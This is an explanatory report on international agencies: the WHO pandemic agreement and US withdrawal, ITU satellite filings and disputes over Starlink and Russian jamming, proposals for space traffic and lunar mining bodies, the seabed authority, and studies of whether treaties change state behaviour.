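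The most demanding part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement is Article 12, on sharing pathogens. Scientists need samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies elsewhere were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under Article 12, countries would share pathogens quickly, and drug companies that joined the system would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, these companies would give the WHO access to about 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices.

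Governments left the details to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but rich and poor countries still disagreed, and the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators at the September round had not settled which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, or what a country must do when it finds a dangerous pathogen.

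The ninth round of negotiations on the WHO pandemic agreement ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Negotiators reported significant progress and planned three more rounds before the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). In October 2026, 153 countries backed a separate UN declaration on pandemics, while the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

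### Do these texts surrender sovereignty?

When the United States left the WHO in January 2026, its government spoke of "freeing itself from its constraints", according to DW. The same statement, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*, blamed "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses. This is wrong if it means that the WHO ordered lockdowns or could order them under the new texts. National and local governments imposed the restrictions of 2020, and the WHO's advice was non-binding under the Regulations then, as it is now.

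The International Health Regulations do constrain governments, but mostly by limiting the restrictions they can impose. A government that wants to close its border has to give reasons and consider milder measures, while keeping shops and schools open breaks no international rule. Governments also have a duty to report outbreaks, though few people who object to the WHO would want other countries to be free of it.

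The WHO's advice can have large effects even though governments don't have to follow it. In April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, where SARS was spreading. Canadian officials protested, and the WHO withdrew the warning within a week, but the city's hotels and restaurants had already lost business. In 2020 YouTube said it would remove videos about the coronavirus that contradicted WHO recommendations, so non-binding advice to governments became a rule for people posting videos. Ministers can also cite the WHO to defend unpopular decisions that their own governments made. Voters cannot remove the WHO's leaders, and courts will rarely hear complaints about its advice.

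The other serious complaint is that new regulations can bypass parliaments. Because silence counts as consent, a health minister can bind a country to them by letting the deadline for objections pass. The final text of the 2024 amendments was also ready only in the last days of the Assembly that adopted it, although governments had seen the original proposals more than a year earlier.

A country must actively decide to join the Pandemic Agreement, but its parliament doesn't always have to vote on it. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), on a Canadian activist site, correctly reports that Canada's government would present the agreement to parliament for at least 21 sitting days before the cabinet decided whether to ratify it. That procedure is Canada's own choice. The Assembly's resolution, published by the WHO (2025), leaves each country to consider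 the agreement under its own constitution. In the EU, the Council's decision on the 2024 amendments needed the European Parliament's consent, which it gave on 6 May 2025.

National parliaments could therefore fix much of this, for example by requiring their governments to reject any amendment that parliament has not approved. Ten months is usually enough time for a vote. Parliaments could do less about the pathogen annex, which will reach them as a finished text that about 190 governments have spent years negotiating.

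### The American withdrawal

The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. Steven Solomon, the organisation's principal legal officer, says its drafters left one out because they wanted every country to belong. Only the United States reserved a right to withdraw when it joined, in 1948, provided it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current financial year. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and his government declared it complete on 22 January 2026. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, a debt of $278 million according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) and about $260 million according to other reports.

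Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law who directs a WHO centre, says it is unlawful for the United States to leave without paying what it owes. He argues in Fortune (2026) that only Congress can withdraw the country, because Congress approved joining. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replies that a sovereign country may leave when it likes. The wording of the 1948 reservation supports Gostin, but he accepts that nothing is likely to stop the president.

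The other members have avoided ruling on the American withdrawal. When the Assembly met in May 2026, the WHO had not confirmed it or Argentina's. Diplomats preferred to leave the American position in a "grey zone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises*. The WHO took a similar approach when the Soviet Union and its allies walked out in 1949 and 1950, listing them as inactive members. They returned within a decade.

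The United States had been the largest funder, giving more than $1.2 billion in 2022 and 2023, or roughly 18% of the budget, according to Polskie Radio. Only about a fifth of that was dues. The rest was voluntary, so an American government could have stopped paying it without leaving the WHO. According to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025), members set the base budget for 2026 and 2027 at $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than the secretariat had first proposed, and agreed to raise their dues by 20%. The WHO halved its senior management team and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its jobs.

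By May 2026 the WHO had raised most of the money it needed for its two-year budget, Surie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told AFP. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

The United States plans to get information on outbreaks through agreements with individual countries instead of from the WHO. Gostin expects it to sign no more than a couple of dozen, and doubts that China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one. Even Schaefer hopes the United States can keep using the WHO's system for spotting outbreaks, because building another would be very difficult. On the day the withdrawal took effect, a senior American health official said the government was discussing whether to send scientists to the WHO's February meeting on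 the next flu vaccine.

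## Who shares out radio frequencies and orbits, and what would a stronger space body need?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 members, keeps the register that settles which satellite operator has first claim to a radio frequency. Its rules are binding, unlike the WHO's advice in an emergency, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. No international body directs traffic in orbit or licenses mining on the Moon. Only the International Seabed Authority licenses companies to look for minerals outside any state's territory.

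### Why radio needs a treaty

Two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other where their signals overlap, and radio waves cross borders. Satellites make this problem larger because one at a height of 36,000 km can reach about a third of the Earth. A satellite at that height above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still and a rooftop dish can point at it permanently. Satellites in this geostationary orbit that use the same frequencies often need about two degrees between them, which leaves roughly 180 places (360 ÷ 2).

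The Radio Regulations, a treaty among ITU members, divide the spectrum into bands and give each band to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellite links. Governments then license individual users at home. A World Radiocommunication Conference revises the treaty every three or four years. Each member has one vote, but delegates nearly always work by consensus, and a government may enter reservations when it signs. Delegates from 163 of the then 193 members attended the 2019 conference (Matas 2020, *WRC-19 Outcome and Challenges*).

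Each conference proposes the agenda for the next, which gives engineers several years to study whether a change would cause interference but also makes the treaty slow to change. Two American think tanks want the next conference, in Shanghai in October 2027, to relax 1990s power limits on low-flying satellites, but no agenda item covers the idea. The United States adopted the change at home in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026).

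### From a filing to the register

A company cannot apply to the ITU for frequencies, so a government has to file for it. The government first sends a notice of the planned orbits and frequencies, which the ITU publishes. The government then requests coordination and supplies full technical details. The date of that request fixes the filing's place in the queue. Governments with earlier filings can object that the new satellites would interfere with theirs, and the newcomer has to negotiate with them. ITU staff then check the plan against the treaty and enter the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. An operator with priority can use a band ahead of its competitors when their uses conflict, as Payload's *Rivada wins waiver on first constellation deployment deadline* explains.

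Allocating frequencies and orbits first come, first served favors governments that file early and ask for a lot. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 geostationary positions, far more than it could use, and after protests it kept fewer than half. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. To stop governments from reserving spectrum they do not use, the ITU gives them seven years from the start of a filing to bring its frequencies into use.

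One satellite used to be enough to meet that deadline, even for a constellation of thousands. In 2019 members added three more deadlines for large constellations in certain bands. According to the ITU, operators must launch 10% of the satellites within two years of the end of the first period, 50% within five years and all of them within seven. For a constellation of 1,000 satellites with a filing dated 1 January 2027, the deadlines are:

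| Deadline | Satellites needed | If the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2034 | 1, working for 90 days | The filing lapses |
| 1 January 2036 | 100 | Constellation capped at ten times the number in orbit |
| 1 January 2039 | 500 | Capped at twice the number in orbit |
| 1 January 2041 | 1,000 | Capped at the number in orbit |

An operator with 300 satellites in orbit in January 2039 would therefore keep priority for 600. It could still launch the other 400, but it would need a new filing, which would rank behind all earlier ones.

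The Radio Regulations Board, made up of 12 specialists elected by member states, decides who gets more time to meet a deadline. Its members serve as individuals, unlike those of ICAO's Council, who vote as states, and they stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments. The Board accepts two reasons for missing a deadline, a delay to another satellite on the same rocket and force majeure, meaning an unforeseeable event beyond the operator's control that made the deadline impossible to meet.

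In July 2026 the Board refused Australia a two-year extension for Optus 11, a satellite running about four years late because of manufacturing problems. The operator had chosen a complex new design, and the Board held that the risk "had been known and accepted" (quoted in Forrester, 2026, *ITU denies Australia’s request for satellite launch delay*).

Liechtenstein had more success. It filed for a constellation of 576 satellites, and Rivada was to build it. SpaceNews reported that the Board waived the 10% deadline in 2023 after Rivada produced evidence of funding and of manufacturing and launch contracts. Rivada did not deploy the constellation, and Liechtenstein turned to another company, Open Cosmos, which launched the first two satellites in January 2026. A failed rocket launch then delayed the rest.

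The Board has now extended the 50% deadline for one of Liechtenstein's two filings to 30 June 2027 and refused to extend the other, according to Fürstentum Liechtenstein's *Frist für liechtensteinisches Satelliten-Filing verlängert*. According to a headline in Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board*, this halved the constellation. Liechtenstein probably lost more than a larger state would have, since it has few other filings to fall back on, but it got a reasoned decision based on evidence.

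The Board can also cancel a filing. At the meeting where it turned down Australia's request, it removed the frequencies of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered three letters about which satellite was using them, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

### Iran, Russia and the limits of the Board

The Board has much less power when a government objects to how an operator uses a working satellite. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, operates in Iran through terminals that the government has not licensed. Under the Radio Regulations, nobody may run a private transmitter without a licence from the government of the territory. SpaceX uses filings that Norway made, with the United States as an associated government, so Iran's complaint is against those two governments. In October 2023 the Board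 asked both to have the terminals disabled immediately, de Selding reports in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*.

Norway replied that its operator could not practicably check the location of every terminal, and later that no rule explicitly required it to act. According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, the Board answered that Starlink had located and switched off more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area. In March 2026 the Board found Norway in breach of the rules but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States said the Board had already exceeded its mandate. Neither government replied to the Board's next questions, and the Board will report the problem to the Shanghai conference.

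Space Intel Report described the Board's method as asking governments to "provide clarification" and then "provide further clarification". After more than three years of these requests, the terminals have not been switched off.

Iran has the better legal case, because the licence rule applies whatever a government's reasons for refusing one. But the Iranian government censors the internet heavily and has cut it off during protests, and Starlink is one of the few ways around the controls. The Board has no mandate to consider this. A stronger ITU with the power to suspend Starlink would have helped the Iranian state exercise its sovereignty and left many Iranians without a connection.

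The filing system has served Iran better. After war began on 28 February 2026, ITU staff recorded an objection on Iran's behalf to any new filing that might affect the country. By July, Iranian officials were sending their own objections again.

In the second dispute, the complaints are against Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania say that transmitters on Russian territory disrupt satellite navigation for aircraft and ships, and some also report trouble on mobile phone networks. In July 2025 the Board concluded that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and that a war between two countries does not excuse them from their duties to others. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* records that the Board "strongly urged" Russia to stop, and urged it again in March 2026. When the Board met that summer, Lithuania was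 still reporting interference and Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports.

In 2024 France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden complained about interference with their satellites, which they and the operators Eutelsat and SES blamed on Russia. In 2026 Russia complained that Ukraine was jamming a Russian television satellite, and the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules.

The same procedure ended a dispute in the Middle East. Jordan and Egypt had complained that interference from Israel was disrupting navigation signals. ITU staff brought the three governments together on 10 July 2025, and Israel agreed to transmit the interfering signals only against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November nobody had complained again. Israel wanted to settle with two neighbours it has peace treaties with, whereas Russia has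 no such reason to accommodate the Baltic states while it is at war in Ukraine.

In November 2026, 179 of the ITU's members met in Doha for the conference that sets the union's direction for four years. The priorities listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) include AI standards, undersea cables and spectrum for lunar exploration, but no new means of enforcement.

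Members have used their votes against Russia. RCC, a communications group of former Soviet states, had approved a list of candidates for the Board and the ITU's Council that included Russia's. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) does not list Russia among the winners for either body. A Lithuanian and an American won seats on the Board. Governments had reasons besides radio interference to vote against Russia, chiefly its invasion of Ukraine.

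### States answer for their companies

Satellites also take up room in orbit, and the main treaty on outer space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, creates no agency. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II forbids states to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty or by using or occupying them. A place in the ITU's register therefore gives a right to use a frequency but no property rights. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, but other countries ignored the claim.

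Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. States seldom accept this much responsibility for private business. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object must pay for damage it causes on the ground even if nobody was at fault, but for damage in orbit only if the state was to blame. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

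In December 2021, China told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It relied on Article VI in asking the Secretary-General to remind states that they are responsible for their companies. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision, and no agency had the job of establishing who was right.

Article VI also lets each government decide how strictly to supervise companies. A company can therefore look for a country with light rules, much as shipowners choose where to register their ships.

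### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, mainly for AI. Starcloud, a start-up, applied for about 88,000, and Jeff Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, for 51,600. Fewer than 20,000 working satellites are in orbit now. Data centres in orbit would get near-constant sunlight and need no land or grid connection, but they would have to shed their heat through large radiators, and launches would have to become far cheaper.

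These plans strain the ITU's rules in two ways. First, filing for a place in the queue costs little compared with building a large constellation, and others must then plan around the filing. In late December 2025 Chinese bodies filed with the ITU for nearly 200,000 satellites. If the 2019 deadlines applied to a million satellites, the operator would need 500,000 in orbit 12 years after filing or lose part of its priority. Members disagree even about how to recover the cost of processing filings. According to the ITU, a working group could not settle the question in 2026 and recommended passing it to the Doha conference.

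National licences also have deadlines, but the regulator that sets them can relax them. In 2026 the FCC relaxed the deadlines for Amazon's internet constellation, with conditions, and SpaceX has asked it to waive the usual deadlines for the data centres.

The second strain is on orbits, which the ITU manages only in connection with radio use. SpaceX plans to move most of the data by laser, which the Radio Regulations don't cover because they stop at 3,000 GHz, well below the frequency of laser light. A data-centre satellite needs only a modest radio link for control, so its operator could follow all the ITU's rules and still crowd other operators' satellites. If a million satellites each lasted five years, as Starlink's are designed to, operators would have to replace 200,000 a year and bring the old ones down safely.

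### An ICAO for space

Collisions are the main danger of a crowded orbit, because each one produces fragments that can hit other satellites. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite struck a working American one, leaving about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. The American military warns operators worldwide of close approaches for free, and the operators then decide between themselves who will move. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved a weather satellite away from a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept the company's engineer from seeing the latest warnings.

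A 2011 book edited by Ram Jakhu, Tommaso Sgobba and Paul Dempsey proposed an "ICAO for space". ICAO, or a new body like it, would write standards for space traffic and debris, and states would apply them when they license launches and satellites. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, they agreed only to discuss such frameworks in the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 members and decides by consensus.

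Such a body would have to bind governments on at least four points:

- Operators must share their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres in a common format.
- One of two satellites on a collision course must have a duty to move.
- Operators must remove satellites within a fixed time after they stop working. UN guidelines from 2007 on limiting debris are voluntary, and the FCC has required removal within five years for new satellites in low orbit since 2024.
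- Governments must not destroy satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris, as Russia did in a missile test in November 2021.

A space body could copy ICAO's audits of national regulators fairly easily. ICAO's sanction would be harder to copy, because a government can refuse to let an airliner land but has no practical way to stop a satellite from passing overhead. It can still refuse the operator a licence to serve customers on its territory. The FCC already applies its five-year rule to foreign satellites that want access to the American market, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed a law on the same principle. Refusing licences would work on satellite internet companies, which need customers in many countries, but would do little against military satellites or an orbital data centre that sells computing to its owner.

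Military satellites are also the main source of objections to a stronger space body. The United States, Russia and China do not want to publish every manoeuvre. The Chicago Convention avoided the same problem in aviation by excluding military aircraft, but a similar exemption in space would leave out the weapons tests that have caused some of the worst debris. The United States has preferred voluntary guidelines and objected to the European proposal, saying it would burden American companies. About ten years ago, Russia suggested a UN centre for information on objects in orbit, but the United States, which has the best tracking data, did not support it.

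### The regime that the Moon Agreement promised

Mining, unlike traffic, raises the question of who gets the proceeds. The Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation of the Moon but leaves open whether a company may keep the ice it digs up there. In 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, which declares the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties agree to set up an international regime to govern these resources once exploitation is about to become feasible. The regime is to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

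Only 17 states now belong to the Moon Agreement, and no country that has launched its own astronauts has ever joined. The agreement left the rules for exploiting the Moon's resources undecided, so a government that ratified it would have promised to negotiate them without knowing what it might have to hand over. American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against it in 1980, arguing that no company would invest on such terms. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, about a year and a half after signing the rival Artemis Accords.

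The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020, and more than 60 countries have now joined. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. The accords are not legally binding and create no agency. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already have laws that let companies own what they extract.

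In practice, a safety zone could become a claim to land. The best sites are few because they are near the poles, where ice is thought to lie in permanently shadowed craters and nearby ridges get sunlight for most of the year. Supporters of the accords answer that the zones are temporary and that the Outer Space Treaty's duty to respect others' activities already implies something like them. Nobody can test either view until two operators want the same crater. Russia and China have stayed out of the accords and plan a lunar station of their own.

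### The agency that licenses the deep seabed

The kind of regime that the Moon Agreement promised exists for one other place, the seabed beyond national limits. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals there the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them for its members, about 170 states and the EU. These minerals include nickel, cobalt and manganese, found in potato-sized lumps on the floor of the Pacific.

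A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a member state as sponsor and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. It proposes an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority gives it one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, which does not yet operate. Contractors must admit the Authority's inspectors to their ships. The Authority can fine them or cancel their contracts, and a special chamber of a tribunal in Hamburg hears disputes. On paper, the Authority has more power over companies than any other UN-linked body does.

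The International Seabed Authority has signed about 30 contracts to explore but none to mine commercially, because its members have not agreed on mining rules after more than a decade of negotiation. About 40 countries want a ban or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining could cause. The Authority would get part of its income from mining while judging whether mining is safe, and critics have accused its secretariat of being too close to the industry. Its 36-member Council is divided into groups of consumers, investors, exporters and others, and a majority within any group can block most of the Council's important decisions.

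The United States helped negotiate the convention and then refused to join it. President Reagan objected to terms such as the compulsory transfer of mining technology. In 1994 the other states removed most of what he disliked and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Council, but the Senate has never voted on membership.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, applied within days through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

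China and the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said that going ahead alone would violate international law. The United States answers that a state outside the convention keeps the older freedom to use the high seas. This argument has some force for a state that refused to join from the start, although almost every other government regards the common-heritage rule as binding on all states.

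The Authority cannot fine a country that never joined, but the convention obliges its members not to recognise anyone's title to minerals taken outside its rules. A shipper, refinery or buyer in a member state could therefore face legal trouble for handling them. The Authority's future depends more on whether its members act on that duty than on the finished mining rules.

### A resource authority for the Moon

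A lunar resource authority on the seabed model would have to set binding rules for states on who may mine where, for how long, how far others must keep away and what miners owe everyone else. It would need the United States and China, the states most likely to mine first, as members. The United States stayed out of the seabed treaty even after other states gave way on most points. In 2020 an American executive order rejected the idea of space as a global commons and directed officials to oppose attempts to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. China and Russia say they prefer talks at the UN, but neither has joined the Moon Agreement. Many developing countries want a share of the proceeds and have less reason to accept a body that only allocates sites.

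A weaker version would look more like the ITU. In 2019 a working group of officials, companies and academics in The Hague proposed an international registry in which operators could record a temporary priority right to a site, with benefit sharing but no compulsory payments. Letting filings lapse when sites go unused would guard against hoarding, which Tonga attempted with orbital slots. The registry would not need inspectors at first, because other countries' spacecraft can photograph the surface. It would still have to decide who came first. The Starlink case suggests that a state that lost might stop responding.

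A working group of the UN committee on outer space is due to finish recommended principles on space resources in 2027. They will not be binding, and any member can block them.

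## Do international agencies change what states do?

Mexico changed its aviation law to recover an American safety rating. Norway has left Starlink running in Iran, although the Radio Regulations Board found it in breach of the rules. Single cases like these can support almost any view of international agencies, so researchers have also compared large numbers of treaties. Most of this work measures treaties, which are an imperfect substitute for agencies because similar treaties can have very different staff and budgets behind them.

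### Eighty-two studies pooled

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined 82 statistical studies covering 53 treaties. The researchers searched 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine.

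The studies measured things as different as child labour, pollution and trade, so the team converted the results to a common scale, the z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved the result. If members of a treaty cut a pollutant by 6% more than other countries, with a standard error of 3%, the z-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is 2, which researchers usually consider too large to be luck. A difference of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.1% also gives 2. The z-statistic is therefore a much better guide to how clearly a study detected an effect than to how large the effect was.

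Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

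The team also compared four ways of holding members to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, but among other treaties, only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, defines enforcement in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Treaties negotiated by a few governments also did better than those signed by hundreds.

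The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparisons by enforcement and by number of countries in advance, so these patterns did not come from searching the results afterwards. But the link between penalties and results may partly reflect which treaties include penalties. Governments that expect to keep a promise lose little by accepting penalties, so the treaties with penalty clauses may simply be the ones that would have worked anyway.

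The timing of the changes raises a similar doubt. Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. The researchers infer that negotiation itself persuades governments to change. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

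Steven Hoffman, who led the study, considers its finding on enforcement relevant to the WHO's Health Regulations and pandemic treaty, whose members chose review without penalties. His warning is reasonable, but the six policy areas in the results did not include health, aviation or telecommunications.

### Countries choose their treaties

Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join often already intended to do what the treaty requires. Researchers call this selection. They can adjust for measurable differences, such as wealth, but a government's intentions are much harder to measure.

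Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, used a placebo test to measure how much selection distorts results. They reran 94 analyses from 16 published studies of subjects with little connection to trade, including torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. To each analysis they added one variable, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). By chance, membership should have appeared to matter in about 10% of the analyses. It appeared to matter in 34%, and seemed to raise life expectancy by about 2%.

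The researchers then tested a treaty on trade in endangered species, which appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections did not remove these false results, and some corrections created new ones.

This weakens the favourable results in the pooled studies. Two of the largest social benefits in those studies, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, were attributed to GATT, and both look like the links that Chaudoin and colleagues got from their placebo. Hoffman and colleagues rated only 2 of their 82 studies at serious risk of bias, which now seems too few.

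Findings that a treaty had no effect are more reliable than findings that it worked. The countries most willing to comply are usually the first to join, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. A treaty that shows no effect despite this bias has probably done little. Human rights treaties may be an exception if repressive governments have their own reasons to sign.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and also restrain them once they have joined. They studied a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments abroad. They matched countries that had made the commitment with similar ones that had not, and still found a substantial effect.

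### Why most states keep most of their promises

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly obey treaties, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. In their view, breaches usually come from unclear wording, too little money or trained staff, or economic and social changes that a government cannot control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, financial and technical help, and openness, since a government gains less from a breach it expects others to notice. They added that sanctions work mainly against weak countries and that only the major powers can impose them alone.

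*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high, but points out that states choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper compares this to a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. A better measure than compliance is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

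Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a simple model where two countries cut tariffs and the victim of cheating retaliates for a number of rounds, the treaty holds only if:

gain from cheating once ≤ loss per round of retaliation × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here n is the number of rounds and d is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95, so a government weighs two rounds of retaliation as heavily as 1.85 rounds of immediate losses, and permanent retaliation as heavily as 19. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect one that cuts them by more than about 37%.

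The history of arms control and trade gives this argument some support. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty of 1979 would have let the American and Soviet arsenals grow by 50 to 70%, so it required little that either side had not already planned. Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling, and members had authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings automatic unless every member opposed them.

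Some breaches were plainly deliberate. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than announced, though both had the shipbuilding skill to comply.

The argument is weakest on treaties that made deep cuts without formal penalties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet weapons, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier course is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but anyone can explain away a successful treaty by saying that its members must have wanted the result.

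The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is also hard to classify. Most of the early cuts came before ratification, which suggests that the treaty at first required little that states would not have done anyway. Governments later tightened it until it ended nearly all production of these chemicals. A fund for poorer members and restrictions on trade with non-members both contributed, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

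Each school is probably right about some breaches. Lending inspectors to an understaffed aviation regulator addresses the cause of its failures. Technical assistance would not have stopped Russia from jamming satellite navigation, because the jamming was deliberate.

### Nuclear weapons and air crashes

Selection causes the most trouble in research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons, and five of them had done so before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out to keep the option of building them, while most members never had the industry or the wish to do so. Members would therefore have been less likely than non-members to build nuclear weapons even if the treaty had no effect.

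Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, draws on a table of 13 studies compiled by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Six of the studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own 2016 study tried to account for states' reasons for joining and still found members less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS questions whether any statistical method can isolate the treaty's effect.

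Fuhrmann and Lupu's explanation is at least plausible. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists two ways the treaty could work: inspections give governments better information about their neighbours, which makes cheating riskier, and membership strengthens domestic opponents of a bomb.

South Korea shows how hard it is to separate the treaty's effect from other influences. It ratified the NPT in 1975 while exploring a weapons programme, then gave the programme up under heavy pressure from the United States, which had troops defending the country. Washington could cite South Korea's treaty commitment, but South Korea also risked losing the alliance.

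Audits have clearly changed aviation regulators, as they did in Thailand, but a rise in a country's audit score is not in itself evidence that the change prevented a crash. Almost every regulator has a percentage score, and fatal accidents are easy to count, but airlines worldwide have about ten or fewer in a typical year, so most countries have none, whatever their score. Countries with low scores also tend to be poorer, with older aircraft and fewer radars, and would probably have more crashes even with excellent regulators. An airliner may also crash in a country that did not license its airline.

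### How often states leave

States rarely leave international organisations, which may suggest that agencies do not take a great deal from their members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. The rate has not risen recently, about half of the states that left came back, and about 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal.

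States often threaten to leave international bodies as a way to bargain. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, other members hurried to carry out an earlier promise on defence spending. The United States gave notice in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. It returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

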